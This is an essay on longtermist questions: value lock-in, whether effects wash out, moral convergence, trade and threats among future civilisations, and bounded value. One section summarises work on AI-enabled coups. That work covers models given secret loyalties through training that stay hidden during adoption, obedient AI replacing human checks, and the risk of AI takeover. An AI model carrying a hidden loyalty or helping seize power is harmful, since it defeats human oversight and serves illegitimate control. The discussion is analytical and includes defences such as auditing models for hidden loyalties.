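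New technology is a harder case, because AI would probably speed up its development before any slowdown. Inventions have changed values by changing how people live and communicate. Agriculture brought larger groups of people together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. If AI greatly sped up discoveries and political change, people might live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that leaders might have to make society far more stable just to keep their power and stay safe during their own lifetimes.

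This source of change could weaken even before technological maturity ended it, if one coalition became so dominant that no invention would let outsiders overtake it. A commenter on MacAskill's post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* argues more generally that technological, economic and demographic changes cause much of the change in values and institutions, so values and institutions should also change more slowly once the burst of growth after AGI ends. The argument is fairly persuasive, but it supports only a slowdown, and a society whose values changed a thousand times more slowly than ours could still become unrecognisable within a million years.

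AI alone wouldn't end foreign intervention. That would take a world government, a dominant power or borders that nobody could breach. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a world government a real possibility. They point out that it hasn't been technologically feasible for long, so its absence so far is weak evidence that one won't form.

Even perfectly secure borders might not be enough to preserve a regime. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system partly because they could see that people in freer societies were richer and happier. MacAskill similarly says that defence dominance wouldn't amount to lock-in on its own, because ideas can spread without any change in who owns what. To prevent this, a government would need more than strong defences. It could try to censor foreign ideas or design citizens who would be indifferent to them.

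A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MacAskill's post argues that one culture couldn't stay dominant across many star systems, because signals can't travel faster than light and the settlements would communicate too rarely to stop them diverging. Settlers could carry identical copies of an AGI that enforced the same constitution without regular instructions from home. But if one settlement's copies went wrong, its neighbours might not find out for years, and might then be unable to intervene.

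### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for rulers who use each period of secure power to secure a longer one. He adapts it from "longevity escape velocity" in ageing research, the point at which life expectancy starts to rise faster than people age. Someone alive at that point could live indefinitely, even though nobody had yet invented a complete cure for ageing. Similarly, society could pass a point of no return well before anyone had the means to hold power forever. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach lock-in escape velocity, given how soon AGI might arrive.

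Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give three reasons why a gradual start would be easier. Rulers could spread the cost over time, learn to build more stable AI systems as they went, and put off deciding exactly what they wanted to preserve. A group unsure of its values could first make society safe from disruption, then spend centuries becoming more confident about its values, and there might be no single moment when it locked them in.

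Whether this process works depends on how quickly the risk of collapse falls. If an order has a 10% chance of collapsing in every period, its chance of surviving 20 periods is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and it is certain to collapse eventually. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves each period, most of the danger comes in the first few periods, and the order has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

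A falling risk of collapse isn't always enough for an arrangement to last forever. If the risk is 10% in the first period, half of 10% in the second, a third of 10% in the third and so on, it approaches zero. But the sum of the risks grows without limit, so the arrangement is certain to collapse eventually.

| Risk of collapse in successive periods | Chance of surviving 20 periods | Chance of surviving a million periods | Chance of lasting indefinitely |
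|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%… | 12% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | 69% | 24% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… | 81% | 81% | 81% |

MacAskill states the general condition in a footnote. If *h*(*t*) is the rate at which an order risks collapsing at time *t*, its chance of surviving until time *T* is

*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*).

The order has some chance of lasting for ever only if the integral stays finite as *T* grows without limit. This requires the risk to eventually fall faster than 1/*t*.

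An order can fail to meet this demanding condition even if its secure periods keep getting longer. Suppose the first period lasts 10 years, each later period lasts twice as long as the one before, and every period carries a 10% risk of collapse. The yearly risk then falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, which is slightly too slow to meet the condition. The order would have a 12% chance of surviving 20 periods, or about ten million years, and about a 2% chance of lasting a trillion years, but no chance of lasting for ever. Even so, an effect with a 12% chance of lasting ten million years has hardly washed out in the ordinary sense.

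The dispute is therefore over whether the risks would shrink fast enough. They might, because a secure regime could study its weaknesses, eliminate its rivals and reach a point where no new inventions threatened it. A sceptic can reply that some risks may never fall below a certain level. If a regime could never reduce its risk of collapse below one in a million per year, it would have at most about a 37% chance of lasting a million years, and less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting ten million.

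Nobody knows which pattern is right, and this uncertainty favours MacAskill more than the sceptics. Someone who thinks the constant risk and the halving risk are equally likely should give the order about a 41% chance of lasting indefinitely. To put the chance close to zero, sceptics need to be confident that the risk wouldn't fall quickly.

The argument also assumes that rulers would keep wanting to extend their power. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill 2025) describes a hopeful version of the same process, in which a one-month pause in AI development gives leaders time to realise that they need a longer one. A commenter, Jacob Watts, pointed out that the example of the rulers holds their motives fixed, while people who pause to reflect may change their minds. Rulers might change their minds too, and after 40 secure years they might not care about keeping power for the next 80.

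MacAskill argues that power helps people protect almost anything they value, so they usually have a reason to keep it. He also lists past attempts to crush rival beliefs, such as the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Even people with better motives might think it reckless to leave any chance of fascists one day taking over. These examples show that some people would try to entrench their values, but not that anyone would keep trying for thousands of years, which no one has yet had the chance to do.

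### Competition and changing values

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he says he considers lock-in one of the weakest parts of the case. He describes his original discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it.

Karnofsky thinks technology could greatly reduce most sources of change. Governments could monitor what they now miss, and new generations might stop replacing old ones. Leaders might lose interest in reform once there was little left to improve. He sees competition between societies as the main exception, because a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad, and better technology would help the attackers too.

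Karnofsky offers some reasons why competition might end anyway. A country that automated research a few months before its rivals could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology and then take over. Fear of this might lead the major powers to divide up the galaxy in advance and promise not to enter one another's territory. Space settlements might also be easier to defend than to attack. He says only that competition might or might not last.

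Even if competition continued, the future might not be open. Karnofsky distinguishes three kinds of long-run future. In one, governments fix whatever features of society they choose. In another, constant military competition fills the galaxy with the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings, who may do little except gather resources. The third is a world of real freedom and unpredictability, perhaps because people deliberately protected it. He argues that if this century determines which of them comes about, its effects will be enormous, even if the result is the unpredictable world. This seems right as long as that world would last. If it could later turn into either of the others, this century would have decided much less.

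Hanson raises more fundamental objections in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argues that immortality isn't enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software also "consistently rots", even though it doesn't age. He also argues that immortality doesn't give anyone control of the world, since many immortal beings could compete with one another.

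One reply is that organisations change largely because their members do. A commenter on Hanson's essay mentions founders leaving and a firm's secrets getting lost or diluted. An institution run by AGI could keep copies of its founders and its secrets. Software rot has a similar explanation, since an unchanged program can stop working because the machines and other programs around it have changed. An institution that prevented such changes could avoid the problem.

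This reply works best for an institution that is willing to stagnate. But if a society can stay the same only by avoiding new ideas, and avoiding them makes it less competitive, then a society with rivals may have to choose between preserving its values and preserving its power. Hanson's two objections are therefore more convincing together.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AI could mostly stop competition from favouring some values over others. Today a society's values affect how well it fights and grows, because people work harder for some causes than for others. AI systems might be equally good at military and economic work whatever their ultimate goals. A society devoted to art could then employ AI generals and engineers as capable as those of a society devoted to conquest.

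But the two societies might still spend their resources differently. If their economies started at the same size, and the artists' grew by 2% a year and the conquerors' by 3%, the conquerors' would be about 17,000 times larger after a thousand years. The artists could avoid this by investing everything now and making their art later, when there was nothing left to compete for. Competition would then favour patience rather than any particular goal. It is much less clear whether a society could postpone what it cared about for thousands of years without forgetting why.

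Hanson leaves open the possibility of lasting effects. He thinks competition may make values converge in the long run, but expects this to happen much faster if people create central authorities to regulate competition. MacAskill has proposed limiting competition to leave time for moral reflection, and Hanson warns that any power strong enough to enforce such limits could end up fixing values for good. Hanson therefore shares MacAskill's worry about lock-in, and here they differ mainly over who is likely to cause it.

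### What would follow if effects did fade?

If the wash-out objection were correct, it would undermine the long-run case for preventing AI takeover, which many of the people who raise the objection accept. An AI civilisation would probably continue after a takeover, so someone who thinks nobody can predict how good a civilised future will be can't say that preventing the takeover would improve the long-run future. There would still be strong reasons to prevent it to protect the people alive at the time.

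Sceptics could reply that human futures resemble one another far more than they resemble an AI future, so we can compare human control with AI control even if we can't compare human futures with each other. MacAskill answers that human-directed futures probably differ dramatically in value too. Sceptics could also say that an AI takeover would have permanent effects while a change of government would not. But the difference in values would last only if the AI systems kept their goals for millions of years. If they could, human rulers could presumably use AI systems to preserve human goals for as long.

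The special status of extinction is also open to doubt. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would evolve high intelligence and rebuild civilisation while the Earth remained habitable. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances are taken as 50%, the probability that some other civilisation would replace humanity is 75%.

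If these replacements would be as good, on average, as a human civilisation, preventing extinction would be worth 75% less to the long-run future than it first appears, to use MacAskill's example figure. The reduction could be smaller, because an event that killed every human might also leave the Earth unable to support a successor, or larger, if the replacements would be better than humanity. Either way, someone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the far future has to compare different civilisations, the kind of judgement the wash-out objection was supposed to avoid.

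MacAskill's personal judgement, which doesn't come from a model, is that events this century will, in expectation, reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. A fall of a third would reduce the standard deviation by only about 18%, so most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100. He expects most of the reduction to come from something other than extinction or disempowerment by AI, such as which people hold power when AGI arrives and what they do with it.

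## If AI stays under human control, will the future be good?

Human control of AI always means control by particular people. Bostrom (1997), in *Attractors and Values*, complained that political discussions often leave it unclear who "we" are. He pointed out that all living humans together could create a society without crime, but two of them couldn't. The claim that humanity would use aligned AI well is similarly unclear, because it doesn't specify whether billions of voters, a cabinet or one person would direct the AI.

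### How obedient AI could concentrate power

Loyal AI soldiers and officials could help someone seize power as well as keep it. A coup today needs many people to cooperate, and they can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to reverse Gorbachev's reforms. Troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could seize power without other people's cooperation. A head of state could openly replace staff with personally loyal AI systems, until nobody in the chain of command would object to an illegal order. Someone with access to a model's training could instead give it a secret loyalty that would stay hidden while armies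 and ministries adopted the model. Or the leaders of the most advanced AI project could keep its best systems for themselves, which would give them the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers that no opponent could match.

Alignment doesn't prevent any of this, and reliable alignment makes some of it easier. Someone plotting to seize power has a reason to hesitate if their robot soldiers might have aims of their own, and making the soldiers dependable would remove that reason. The new ruler could then use the same systems to enforce the regime for as long as any AGI-enforced institution could last. If the systems were less reliable, an attempted human tyranny could end in an AI takeover, because the plotters would have to give them weapons and authority while few people could supervise them.

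Designers could also build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies and governments to adopt rules requiring this, check models for hidden loyalties and share access to the strongest systems among several bodies that can watch one another. These measures are sensible, but they would restrain the heads of governments and AI companies, who are the people best placed to adopt them.

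### The pull towards the best future

Who seized power would matter less if every ruler eventually came to want the right things. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of drafts of their Forethought paper *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) believed this even of a global dictator. These readers thought that, under good conditions, the dictator would work out what makes a future valuable, come to want such a future and mostly succeed in bringing it about.

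Bostrom once tentatively suggested something similar about whole civilisations. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) urged people who care about the far future to consider every lasting change in civilisation's course, not just existential catastrophes. Bostrom replied by email that there was "a thought" that many sufficiently good civilisations would, over time, get ever closer to the best possible track. He also granted that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously in some scenarios, and that the long-run outcome might vary with them.

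A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might also be good enough to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi compare this idea to a planet's gravity, in which a passing object either escapes or falls in. If the idea is right, solving alignment would go a long way towards securing a good future, because most human societies that kept control of AI would presumably start out good enough to achieve the 90%.

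Bostrom's 1997 post begins to explain how the range of possible futures could narrow. Better technology lets people change the world to fit their desires, and change their desires to the ones they would like to have. Many present desires would disappear. For example, people who play golf only for fun might stop if they could get more fun by stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. Only basic goals would be left, and if influential people share just a few of those, history has only a few possible outcomes.

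This mechanism could lead civilisations to converge on a bad future. Bostrom himself imagined a case in which every civilisation like ours produces one of two extremely zealous religions. Whichever religion appears uses drugs and electrodes to win converts, takes over the Earth and then turns as much of the cosmos as it can into giant centrifuges that spin trillions of inscriptions in praise of its god. These civilisations converge strongly, but on something that almost nobody outside the religion would value. He also listed maximal pleasure, maximal reproduction and annihilation among the basic goals that might win out.

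An immortal dictator is an even harder case for the argument. Such a ruler has no rivals, so competition can't change the regime. MacAskill and Assadi point out that the dictator might learn what is good and not care. If moral knowledge changes what people want, a dictator who likes their present aims has a reason to avoid learning it. They could ban moral inquiry, or commit their resources irrevocably before hearing the arguments.

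Beckstead replied to Bostrom that the size of the future alone can't show that preventing existential catastrophe matters more than other lasting improvements, unless we can be highly confident that civilisations converge on something close to the best outcome. That seems the right standard, and the argument for convergence falls well short of it. The argument also leaves "sufficiently good" civilisations undefined. If the phrase covers only those whose leaders already want to find out what is right and do it, the claim that they converge is plausible but excludes most governments in history.

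### Would enough wealth make people generous?

Another argument for optimism needs no moral discoveries. It assumes that people care a great deal about themselves and at least a little about doing good, and that the first kind of want is easier to satisfy. MacAskill and Assadi write a person's utility as

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*),

where *x* is what the person spends on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral aims. The function *f* flattens out, because a tenth house adds less to life than the first. The function *g* is a straight line or close to one, because rescuing the thousandth child matters about as much as rescuing the first. Economists call this kind of utility quasilinear.

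Suppose a person values spending *x* dollars on themselves at *f*(*x*) = ln *x*, and spending *y* dollars on moral aims at *g*(*y*) = *y*/1,000,000. An extra dollar spent on themselves adds 1/*x*, while an extra dollar spent on moral aims adds one millionth, so they prefer to spend on themselves only while *x* is below $1 million. A person with $1 million spends all of it on themselves. A person with $1 trillion keeps $1 million and devotes the other 99.9999% to moral aims. If they cared a hundred times less about morality, they would keep $100 million and still devote 99.99% to moral aims. The people who decide what happens to the galaxies might be millions or billions of times richer than people today, so even if they cared only slightly about doing good, they could end up devoting nearly all their resources to it.

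The algebra is right, but it shows only that very wealthy people will spend most of their money on whichever desire weakens most slowly as they spend more on it, and some selfish desires hardly weaken at all. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want to collect as many galaxies as possible. Rivalry has the same effect. One person's wish to be the richest of all is satisfied once they are, but if two people have that wish, no amount of wealth will satisfy both. The algebra also applies to desires that people mistakenly believe are moral, such as the desire to spend a trillion dollars on temples for a god who doesn't exist.

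Billionaires own about $16 trillion in total, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard this as weak evidence against the argument. It is weak because some billionaires plan to give later, and all of them have far less wealth than someone who owned a galaxy would. Still, if the argument is right, people should already give a larger share as they get richer, but within rich countries the correlation between wealth and the share given may even be negative.

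Generous people might instead come to own more over time. Someone who cares as much about people in a thousand years as about people now has a reason to invest what others would spend, and will eventually be richer than those others. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that misers and fanatics can be just as patient. And if somebody divides up the galaxies within a few decades of AGI, patient investors won't have had time to get richer than everyone else.

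If people pursue only their own interests, they could all live wonderfully and still leave most of the future's potential value unrealised. Adam Smith observed that butchers and bakers provide our dinner out of self-interest, and humanity grew vastly richer although hardly anyone was trying to enrich it. But trade mostly rewards people for benefiting others who can pay, and much of what might matter in the long run has no customer. Self-interested people have little reason to create additional happy lives that bring them no benefit, and they may have a reason to create miserable servants.

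### Agreement through shared evidence

A defender of convergence can object that selfish dictators and temple builders are the wrong people to consider. Many people want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would still want to even if convinced that something else was better, wants the good only *de re*. People who want the good *de dicto* have good reason to listen to one another. As they share evidence, their beliefs should converge, and so should their behaviour, since they act on those beliefs.

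Advanced AI strengthens this reply. Two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may disagree only about what effects it would have, and a superintelligent adviser could help settle that. It could also point out errors of reasoning that both would then recognise. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person could run billions of simulations of how their own views would develop over millions of years of thought.

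They accept that all this would remove a lot of disagreement, but they doubt that many people want the good *de dicto* strongly enough. A politician usually chooses advisers with a similar outlook and asks them how to carry it out. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that, after ages of reflection, they would spend the money on strangers instead, but they buy the present anyway. If an AI told people what their wiser selves believed, many would find those selves alien and ignore them.

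MacAskill and Moorhouse say that agreement would have to be widespread, accurate and motivational to produce a near-best future. Most people with power would have to reach the right view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. In Bostrom's imaginary religions, agreement is widespread and motivating but wrong. If most people agreed that they ought to give far more to charity but didn't do so, they might have the right view without the motivation to act on it.

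Their main argument against expecting such agreement works whether or not moral truths exist independently of what people think. If they do exist, evidence might lead everyone to believe them, but the truth could be so strange that people still wouldn't act on it. If they don't, the "right" view can only mean something like the one a person would hold after ideal reflection, and different people might reach different views. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to maximise happiness, they would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain most of it and what sort of brain or computer produces them most efficiently, and facts and logic alone may not settle those questions.

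Today's broad agreement about health, wealth and freedom is a poor guide to whether people would still agree later. These are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing about what they are for. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart, even if their directions differed only slightly.

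Past moral progress offers some hope, but part of it happened because mistreated people organised and protested. Chickens can't do this, and people now slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds may not do it either if their makers design them never to complain. We also can't easily judge how much progress there has been, because our values came from the same history we are judging.

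These objections are strongest if only a small share of possible futures are close to the best one. If value has a fairly low upper limit, as some moral theories hold, rough agreement might be enough to reach a near-best future.

A narrow target also makes it harder to defend the two-outcome picture, which depends on humans converging on the target and AI systems missing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think shared human preferences are too vague to lead billions of people to one precise answer. Something outside human nature would have to lead them there, such as the strength of the arguments, or something in good experiences that shows anyone who has them that they are good. Either might also lead AI systems or aliens to the same answer. So the more confident someone is that humans would converge on a narrow target, the less reason they have to assume that an AI civilisation would miss it.

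### Trade without agreement

Groups that never agree about values can still make deals, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think such deals are the most likely route to a near-best future if only a narrow range of futures would be that good. In a 2013 email, Bostrom similarly hoped that a future civilisation would find "mutually beneficial compromises" on moral questions it couldn't resolve. If groups made such deals, the right moral view would need only a minority of supporters, perhaps a small one, provided they had some resources and wanted to use them for good.

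Suppose two groups own 101 galaxies, ours and a hundred others. Traditionalists hold nine-tenths of every galaxy, and utilitarians hold the rest. The traditionalists care mainly about a flourishing society close to home. By their standards, the Milky Way is worth 99 points and the hundred other galaxies together are worth one. The utilitarians want as many happy minds as possible, wherever those minds live, so they value all the galaxies equally.

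Without trade, the traditionalists get 90% of what they could hope for and the utilitarians get 10%. The utilitarians could offer their tenth of the Milky Way in exchange for everything the traditionalists own elsewhere.

| | Traditionalists' score | Utilitarians' score |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 90% | 10% |
| Utilitarians take all the other galaxies | 99% | 99% |
| Utilitarians gain the equivalent of one galaxy | 99.9% | 11% |

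In the second row, nobody has changed their mind, yet the future is nearly as good as it could be, whichever group is right about value. The last row shows why this outcome isn't guaranteed. The utilitarians would be better off trading their tenth of our galaxy for even one other galaxy, so traditionalists who bargained hard could keep nearly all the rest. The traditionalists would gain less than one point by their own standards, but if the utilitarians are right, the future would lose most of its value. Whether trade produces a near-best future therefore depends on who captures the gains as well as on whether a deal is possible.

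AI could make such deals much easier to reach. Superintelligent negotiators could find bargains that people would miss, and AI systems could enforce the contracts.

Trade helps much less when both groups want every galaxy. If the traditionalists were instead zealots who wanted as many shrines as possible, no matter where, swapping territory would help nobody, and the utilitarians would stay at 10%. The two groups could still gain if one thing served both purposes. If shrines full of blissful worshippers were 95% as good as plain shrines to the zealots, and 95% as good as pure bliss to the utilitarians, building them everywhere would raise the zealots from 90% to 95% and the utilitarians from 10% to 95%. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that such combinations would be common, because the best use of resources on each view is likely to be very specific.

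The share of resources that supporters of the right view hold before any trading therefore matters a great deal if that view always values more resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists might make up one in a hundred of the people whose wants grow in step with resources, because most other people's wants are easier to satisfy. Altruists could buy out the easily satisfied, but would have to share with the other 99% of people whose wants keep growing. The guess isn't based on data, and it could be too optimistic if great wealth leads many more people to want ever more resources, for example to collect galaxies.

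A coup would do particular damage to this route. Suppose again that one person in a thousand has the right values and would act on them. If everyone in the world has a say, that includes millions of such people. A ruling committee of ten people chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of including one, and a single dictator chosen the same way would have a 0.1% chance of being one. People who seize power aren't a random sample, and the true odds are probably worse.

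Democracy could block trade too, if a majority banned things it merely disliked but a minority valued above everything else. Timing would also affect the terms of a trade. People who are still fairly poor might give up a claim on distant galaxies in return for comfort and security, but they may want the galaxies once they have all the comfort they can use.

### Threats

Bargaining allows extortion as well as trade. Suppose one group cares deeply about animals and another doesn't care at all. The second group could threaten to breed and torment billions of animals unless the first hands over its territory. If the first group gives in, it loses resources it would have used for good. If it refuses and the second group carries out the threat, the result may be worse than if the two had never met. People with the right values may also be less willing to make threats, which would put them at a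 disadvantage.

Even if only a few threats were carried out, they could do enormous harm, because many moral views give suffering more weight than happiness. In a footnote to Forethought's *Better Futures* series, MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as goods. Suppose that resources devoted to suffering do ten times as much harm as the same resources devoted to happiness do good. If carrying out threats used about 9% of all resources, the harm would cancel out the good produced by the other 91%. At a ratio of four to one, it would take 20%. On views that give suffering a thousand times the weight of happiness, 0.1% would be enough.

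A legal system that reliably prevented such threats would remove most of this danger, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that every group would accept one or that it would last. Those who gain from threats would have a reason to vote against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the problem in depth, and there is little public writing on it, partly because people worry that spreading the ideas would make threats more likely.

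In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade later raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%.

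## Is the future likely to be worth nearly everything or nearly nothing?

An estimate that a surviving humanity would achieve 5% to 10% of the possible value is an average, and very different distributions of futures could produce it. For example, there might be a 93% chance of a nearly worthless future and a 7% chance of a near-best one, or almost every future might be worth about 7%. Dichotomy can be true only in the first case, and only if no available action would lead to a future of intermediate value.

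Saying that a future is worth 7% of the best one requires a scale, which Moorhouse and MacAskill define using gambles in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). Extinction with no worthwhile successor scores 0. A best feasible future, meaning one as good as the top one in 10,000 of the ways things could go, scores 1. A future scores 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. They set the threshold for a near-best future at 0.9 and call anything above 0.5 "mostly great".

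On this scale, the claim that most pleasant futures score below 0.5 is startling, because it implies that we should hope for a coin toss between the best future and extinction rather than the certainty of a world that nearly everyone would enjoy. (Hoping for the coin toss wouldn't entitle anyone to choose it for everyone else.) A low-scoring future isn't necessarily bleak, though. According to a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, our own world with all its pain removed might be worth no more than a hundred-thousandth of the best future.

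One argument for Dichotomy is that decent civilisations converge on the good. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Assadi, considers two others that don't depend on anyone's values converging.

### An upper limit on value

MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't hurt others. Wars have stopped, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. If the best possible future would be only slightly better than this, a civilisation that survived and behaved reasonably well would get most of the possible value without aiming at anything very specific.

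This would follow if value had a fairly low upper limit. In the version they discuss, the value of an outcome *o* is

*V*(*o*) = *f*(*v*₁(*o*) + *v*₂(*o*) + … + *v*ₙ(*o*)),

where *v*ᵢ(*o*) is the wellbeing of person *i* in that outcome, or zero if the person never exists. The function *f* always rises as total wellbeing rises, but it never passes a certain limit. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, which climbs almost in a straight line at first and then levels off towards 1.

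The argument depends on where the curve levels off. Suppose one unit is the total wellbeing in a common-sense utopia, and the world today contains a hundredth of a unit. The table shows what share of the maximum value three worlds would have, depending on where the curve begins to flatten.

| Where the curve begins to flatten | Today's world | One common-sense utopia | A thousand such utopias |
|---|---|---|---|
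| 0.001 units | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 unit | 1% | 76% | 100% |
| 1,000 units | 0.001% | 0.1% | 76% |

Only the middle row supports Dichotomy. In the top row, the world has already reached the limit, so there is almost nothing left to gain in the long-run future. In the bottom row, a civilisation could be a utopia and still miss nearly all the value, and survivors might end up anywhere between nearly no value and nearly all of it. A defender of this argument therefore needs a reason to think the limit falls in a fairly narrow range.

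Intuition offers some support. MacAskill and Assadi find it intuitive that a guarantee of common-sense utopia is at least as good as a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good, with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But on the scale built from gambles, this shows only that the utopia is worth at least a thousandth as much as the best future, which is compatible with the bottom row. To show that it is worth more than half as much, people would have to prefer the guaranteed utopia even to a coin toss between extinction and the best future. Many would, but it's hard to know how much of that preference is just aversion to extinction.

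A limit on value also solves a problem in decision theory. If value has no limit, even a tiny chance of a large enough good is worth more than a modest good that is certain. Philosophers call this conclusion fanaticism, and many find it absurd. If value has an upper limit, a small enough chance of even the best outcome is worth very little.

Strangely, the solution makes the value of adding a happy life depend on how much wellbeing exists everywhere else. On the formula above, how much it matters to improve the world today depends partly on how happy the ancient Babylonians were and whether other galaxies contain flourishing aliens. Most people would say neither fact is relevant.

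The possibility of distant aliens also weakens the case for Dichotomy. If the universe already contains vast amounts of wellbeing, then either its value is close to the limit and humanity can add almost nothing, or the limit is so high that everything humanity could add covers only a short stretch of the curve. In the second case, that stretch is nearly straight because the curve is smooth. A civilisation a thousand times larger would then add about a thousand times as much value, and common-sense utopia would again score close to zero.

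MacAskill and Assadi find a further difficulty with very bad futures. They imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings who live very long lives of excruciating pain. Someone can leave this future as it is or gamble on a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly or make the same future ten times larger. If this future would be ten times as bad at ten times the size, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of enlarging it is below 10%. This threshold seems at least fairly plausible. It also seems that making a terrible future much bigger could make it twice as bad, however bad it was already. So badness seems to have no limit corresponding to the limit on goodness.

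Without a floor, bad futures could vary enormously, and making a very bad one less bad could matter more than anything else. The view is also awkward for people who want humanity to survive. If common-sense utopia is near the upper limit, a future that filled the roughly 10²² star systems within reach with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Anyone who gives such a future more than about a one in 10²² chance would have to conclude that human survival is bad in expectation.

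Defenders might answer that hell on this scale is close to impossible, because beings who preferred death would choose it. But whoever created them could take that choice away, for instance to carry out a threat, and the objection needs only a one in 10²² chance of such a hell. The upper limit seems reasonable to believe in but a poor basis for Dichotomy.

### How much better is the best use of resources?

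The other argument allows value to be as large as resources permit. Suppose there is some best thing to make out of matter and energy, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium". If only pleasure matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per joule. The argument assumes that valorium is vastly better than anything else a civilisation is likely to make, a premise they call the "extremity of the best". If so, a future devoted to valorium would be superb, and nearly every other future would be worth close to nothing by comparison.

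The premise should be judged by the things that future people and AI systems are likely to make. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but this doesn't support the premise, because civilisations don't arrange matter at random. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car either, yet General Motors reliably makes working cars.

The precise definition takes some care. Efficiency is the amount of value a use of resources produces per unit. Let *D* be the distribution of efficiency we should expect across future uses of resources, assuming no extinction soon. From it, MacAskill and Assadi construct two narrower distributions:

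- *D*\* covers the ordinary good uses. It leaves out every use with zero or negative value, and every use at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile of *D*.
- *D*° covers the best uses, meaning those at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient one in *D*.

The extremity of the best holds if the average of *D*\* is less than a thousandth of the average of *D*°. For example, if the best uses average a million units of value, the ordinary good uses must average less than a thousand.

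This is a claim about averages, so it can be false even if typical uses are poor. Suppose 99% of the ordinary good uses are almost worthless, but the other 1% are a fifth as good as the best. The ordinary average is then about 0.2% of the best, which is twice what the definition allows. The premise is therefore true only if second-rate uses of resources are both very rare and much worse than the best.

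Very little is known about the shape of *D*. Efficiency can be negative, because resources can produce suffering, so some familiar distributions with long upper tails would need adjustment. Efficiency also has a maximum, at least if value depends on conscious experience and experience depends on computation, because physics limits how much computation a given amount of energy can perform. *D* probably has some extra weight at the very top, since some people will try to do as much good as they can.

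Human experience provides some evidence, at least if pleasure and pain are what matter. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought a person might trade ten years of life for the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. In one survey that asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense, over half said the first was at least twice as intense, and many gave much higher ratios. If such gaps are common near the top of the human range, the best experiences possible for any being could be far better than ordinary ones.

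In laboratory studies of light, sound and weight, the strength of a sensation grows roughly with the logarithm of the strength of the stimulus, a pattern known as a Weber-Fechner law. Each tenfold increase in the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. There is some indication that pleasant feelings behave similarly, which would make extreme pleasures rarer than Russell's testimony implies.

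These findings may not conflict. Within one kind of experience, more of the stimulus might add less and less value, while some kinds of experience remain incomparably better than others. For example, MacAskill and Assadi write that holding your newborn child might be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream, even though holding newborn twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

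Choices between imagined lives are another source of evidence. One choice is between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life so far and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible for any being, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. Most people would probably take the guarantee, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had. Dislike of risk might explain this answer, but the ten good years still look at least as good when the alternative is a certain three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten years that are neither good nor bad.

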